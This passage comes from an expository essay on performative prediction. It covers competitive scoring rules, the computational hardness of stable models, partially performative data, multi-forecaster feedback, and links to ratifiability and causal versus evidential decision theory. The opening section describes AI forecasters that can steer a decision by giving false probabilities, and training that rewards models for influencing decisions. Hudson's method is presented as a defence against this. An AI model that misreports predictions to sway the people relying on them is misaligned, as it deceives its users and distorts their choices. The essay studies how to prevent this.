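Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the average score of the others. Suppose the hospital considers the more hopeful forecast for each option. If both forecasters falsely predict a 95 per cent risk with extra care, the hospital gives none and each receives zero. If one of them instead gave the true figure of 20 per cent, the hospital would give extra care and the honest forecaster would beat the other by (0.95 − 0.2)², or 0.56. A forecaster who falsely claimed that patients would do well without extra care might persuade the hospital, but would then score worse than an honest one.

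A forecaster gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a predictable option, because the other forecasters' scores rise by the same amount. Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the hospital takes the option it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. Among rules that treat outcomes alike, only this form of competition can guarantee this result whatever the hospital's preferences, so a developer is unlikely to get the same protection by accident.

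The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. They also have only a weak reason to be honest about options the hospital doesn't take, unless the hospital sometimes chooses at random. Hudson tested the idea in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, where the training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the action taken but less accurate about the actions overall, and the user's benefit stopped growing early. With the competitive score, the benefit kept growing. Hudson acknowledges that the method still needs testing in more complex environments, especially with real data.

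### Harder cases

A stable forecast can exist and still be very hard to find. If the forecast is a single number and the response is continuous, a forecaster can find it by trying a value, seeing whether the outcome is higher or lower, and narrowing the range. In modern models, which have many parameters, the search can become intractable. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), Ioannis Anagnostides and colleagues showed the same year that finding even one stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by some fixed margin. This means the problem is at least as hard as finding the fixed points that Brouwer's theorem guarantees, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

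Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by letting the forecaster draw a model at random from a mixture. A mixture is stable if no single model would have done better overall on the data the mixture produces. Stable mixtures always exist, even when the response is discontinuous. They ask how many models the forecaster must deploy to find a stable mixture. This number matters because a large social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of observations a day but be able to introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year.

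Earlier methods needed a number of deployments that grew as a power of 1/δ, where δ is the permitted shortfall from perfect stability. Their method, which repeatedly cuts down the set of candidate models, needs roughly d × log(1/δ) deployments if the loss is convex and the model has d parameters. They also prove that, when δ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. In a one-number version for the suspicion rule with identical traders, the journal prints 0.5 and finds that the inspection rate is lower, prints 0.25 and finds that it is higher, and then tries 0.375 and 0.4375. After ten forecasts it has narrowed the range to about a thousandth, with 0.4 inside it, and it can mix the last figures from either side.

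If εβ/γ is at most 1, the forecaster can replace a slightly stricter kind of stable mixture with a single stable model by averaging the parameters of its models. If the ratio is higher, she may have to keep randomizing, which could be awkward for a bank that has to explain to two similar customers why it treated them differently.

In practice, data also change for reasons unrelated to the forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) assumes that a proportion α of the data comes from an outside source and the rest responds to the model. The outside data make retraining more likely to converge, because the limit on sensitivity rises from γ/β to γ/((1 − α)β). Suppose that half the traders in the port with closely spaced duties ignore the forecast, and that 40 per cent of that half always hide. The overall share is then 0.64 − 0.6t, and retraining converges to 0.4 instead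 of swinging between extremes. It would still converge if only slightly more than a sixth of the traders ignored the forecast.

But the outside part can also change. If the share of hiders among the traders who ignore the forecast rose to 60 per cent, the stable forecast would rise to 0.4625, and retraining would take several years to reach it. Lee and Zrnic show that the total excess loss from retraining depends on how far the stable forecast moves over time. Retraining therefore handles slow trends but does poorly when conditions change sharply between rounds.

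A forecaster may also have to account for other forecasters. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) uses a matrix to represent how strongly each forecaster's model can change each forecaster's best response. The matrix's spectral radius is the largest factor by which the network of forecasters can keep amplifying a disturbance. If it is below 1, simultaneous retraining converges to a single stable set of models.

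Suppose two neighbouring ports publish forecasts, and traders at each respond to their own port's forecast with strength 0.5 and to the other's with strength 0.4. The spectral radius is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, so both forecasts settle slowly. If the response to the other port's forecast is 0.6 instead, the spectral radius is 1.1 and the forecasts can swing more widely each year, even though either would settle alone. If only one port's forecast affects the other, the spectral radius stays at 0.5 however strong that effect is, because the disturbance never returns to the port where it began.

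Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases above the threshold in which the forecasters' combined excess loss grows steadily over a limited period, whatever method they use, as long as each relies on local information. The period gets shorter as the spectral radius rises further above 1. No general guarantee therefore extends past the threshold, but particular networks above it may still settle.

### Stability and ratifiability

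A stable forecast still looks best to a forecaster who has seen the outcomes it produces, just as a ratifiable act still looks best to an agent who is sure she will choose it. In both cases, the alternatives are judged in the circumstances that the chosen option brought about or indicated. Finding the optimal forecast instead requires judging each alternative in the circumstances that would go with it. The port's optimal forecast of 0.425 reflects the fact that fewer traders hide when the port prints a higher figure, much as EDT's assessment of one-boxing reflects the fact that one-boxers usually find a full box.

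Like a forecaster when retraining, the reinforcement learner that faced a suspicious office improved its choice at every stage given the office's current behaviour. It missed the best policy because it did not account for how changing its choice would change that behaviour.

Treutlein and Hudson describe a case where the match is exact. A forecaster follows CDT and believes that her report causally affects her score, but that the probability of the outcome depends on the report non-causally. Suppose the traders can predict what the port will print and fix their plans the night before. If the port is about to print 0.425, it should believe that 38.75 per cent of the traders have already planned to hide. Changing the forecast this morning wouldn't change their plans, so by CDT's standards 0.3875 is a better figure to print. Only if the port is about to print 0.4 will it find no better figure.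 A forecaster who followed EDT would print 0.425, because she would treat her choice as evidence of what the traders had planned.

In ordinary performative prediction, though, the influence is causal, because the traders read the forecast and then decide. A CDT forecaster who knew how they would respond and wanted only the lowest loss would therefore print 0.425, and so would an EDT forecaster. The two theories disagree about Newcomb's problem because the boxes are already filled when the player chooses, whereas the traders at the port have not yet decided when the forecast appears. A forecaster who keeps retraining until she reaches 0.4 is not following CDT here, because she ignores her forecast's effect on the traders.

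She may have good reason to leave it out. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer consistent forecasts because people can rely on them when making decisions, not because a forecaster seeking a high score would choose them. Writers on ratifiability usually take the agent's utilities as fixed and disagree about how she should pursue them. Here, someone also has to decide whether the forecaster should aim for a low loss or for figures that turn out to be true.

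The two aims can lead to the same figure. Under the easy-target rule with identical traders, 0.1 and 0.7 are both stable forecasts of the inspection rate. Their squared losses are 0.09 and 0.21, so only 0.1 is optimal. FixDT also recommended 0.1, but because it costs the trader less. The squared loss is lower at 0.1 because inspections are easier to predict when they are rare. If the two stable rates had been 0.1 and 0.9, their losses would have been equal, and minimizing squared loss would not have favored the rate that saves the traders money.
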